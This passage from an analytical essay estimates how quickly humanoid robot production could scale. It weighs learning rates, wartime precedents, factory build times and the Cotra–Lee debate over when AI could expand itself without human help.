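The robot entry is ARK's 50%, given without raw data. The entries for the whole economy, Moore's law and agriculture come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied how progress depends on research effort. Those three rows are a loose guide at best, because they treat research effort as if it were production.

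From these figures, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The result depends heavily on the learning rate chosen. The next table gives the time for 14.2 doublings if the growth rate doubles each time cost halves.

| Learning rate | Years, if the first doubling takes one year | Years, if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (ARK) | 2 | 4 |
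| 21% (whole economy) | 6 | 12 |
| 7% (Unitree's unit cost, 2024–2025) | 12 | 24 |
| No learning | 14 | 28 |

At ARK's rate, making a billion robots a year would be possible within two years of the first capable robot. At the 20% rate that industrial robots achieved between 2010 and 2024, it would take about six years. Falling costs speed up growth only if robots need less labour and equipment to make. A maker can also lower its price by accepting a thinner margin or paying less for motors, but neither makes its factory faster.

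### Would advanced AI shorten the ramp?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects production to grow much faster. Replying to Todd, he guessed that a wartime-style effort run by people could raise humanoid output about tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He guessed that makers would reach an annual output of a billion within about a year if superintelligent AI ran every step and the government waived permits. Others who share this view point out that humanoids and electric cars use many of the same parts, such as batteries, motors and sensors. They also argue that early robots could wear out after a year and still be worth making.

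The wartime record doesn't support growth of tenfold a year. The fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold a year from almost nothing. The one-year forecast is harder to test because no one has seen a superintelligent AI run a factory, but it would require fourteen doublings, or one every 26 days. Tesla's Shanghai plant, one of the fastest on record, took eight months from breaking ground to trial production. At that pace, makers would have time for only one round of construction and conversion to reach a billion robots, and converting every car plant on Earth would supply only about 80 million at current floor-space estimates.

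AI could speed up some parts of opening a factory much more than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that planning, design, ordering and fault-finding take 70% of the time, and that AI makes them ten times as fast while the physical work takes as long as before. The total time falls to 37% of the original, so an eight-month project takes about three months. The physical work limits the speedup to 2.7 times, near the bottom of Todd's guess that superintelligence would make the ramp 2 to 10 times as fast. To go much further, AI would also have to speed up construction and machining, which it could do once it had many capable robots.

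Forethought suggests that AI could speed up production before then by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces, and estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate multiplies gains from better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs. But the best firms probably outperform average ones partly because they have better equipment, which instructions alone would not supply. Even the full tenfold gain would cover only 3.3 of the 14 doublings.

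Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and self-driving cars, expects robot production to grow more slowly. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine Asterisk about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots.

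Lee's forecast is slower than Kokotajlo's but still fast. Output would have to double every 11 to 22 months to go from 55,000 robots a year to 100 million in 10 to 20 years, which is at least as fast as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. Growth would have to be faster still if the first capable robot is a new design that starts from a smaller base. Forethought's one-year doubling time, without any acceleration, would take 14 years to reach a billion, which is within Lee's range. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the working prototype will arrive and whether growth will then speed up.

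Lee's main evidence is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots already seemed to work well when he saw them six years before the debate. The company has grown, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed it down. Thin margins make Starship a weak guide to robots that replace expensive labour, but his point about repairs applies better to them. A humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week is uneconomic no matter how many a factory can make, and learning curves for manufacturing cost do not predict how long a motor lasts.

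Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories with only the textbooks and machines. AgiBot told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up supply chains are "entirely separate challenges". Cotra replies to Lee that companies will train AI on such knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn new tasks by trial and error. Her argument is stronger for gear grinding and assembly than for chipmaking, since robot factories work to looser tolerances and a failed attempt costs less.

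Cotra suspects that AI limits robots more than hardware does, as she thinks it did for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful at once. The evidence from Tesla is mixed, because two of the three problems Musk named in October 2026, reliability and working life, concern hardware. If robots need new hands and longer-lasting joints, manufacturers will have to repeat part of the production ramp-up for the new design.

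Cotra and Lee would both watch hardware as well as AI over the next few years. Cotra wants a graph of improvement in robot hands alongside one of humanoid production, and Lee would watch cost and ease of repair. Lee says that a rapid rise in humanoid numbers, even of mediocre robots, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, but most of the robots went to buyers for whom a breakdown does little harm. Repeat orders from factories that had run the same robots for a year would be better evidence against his view.
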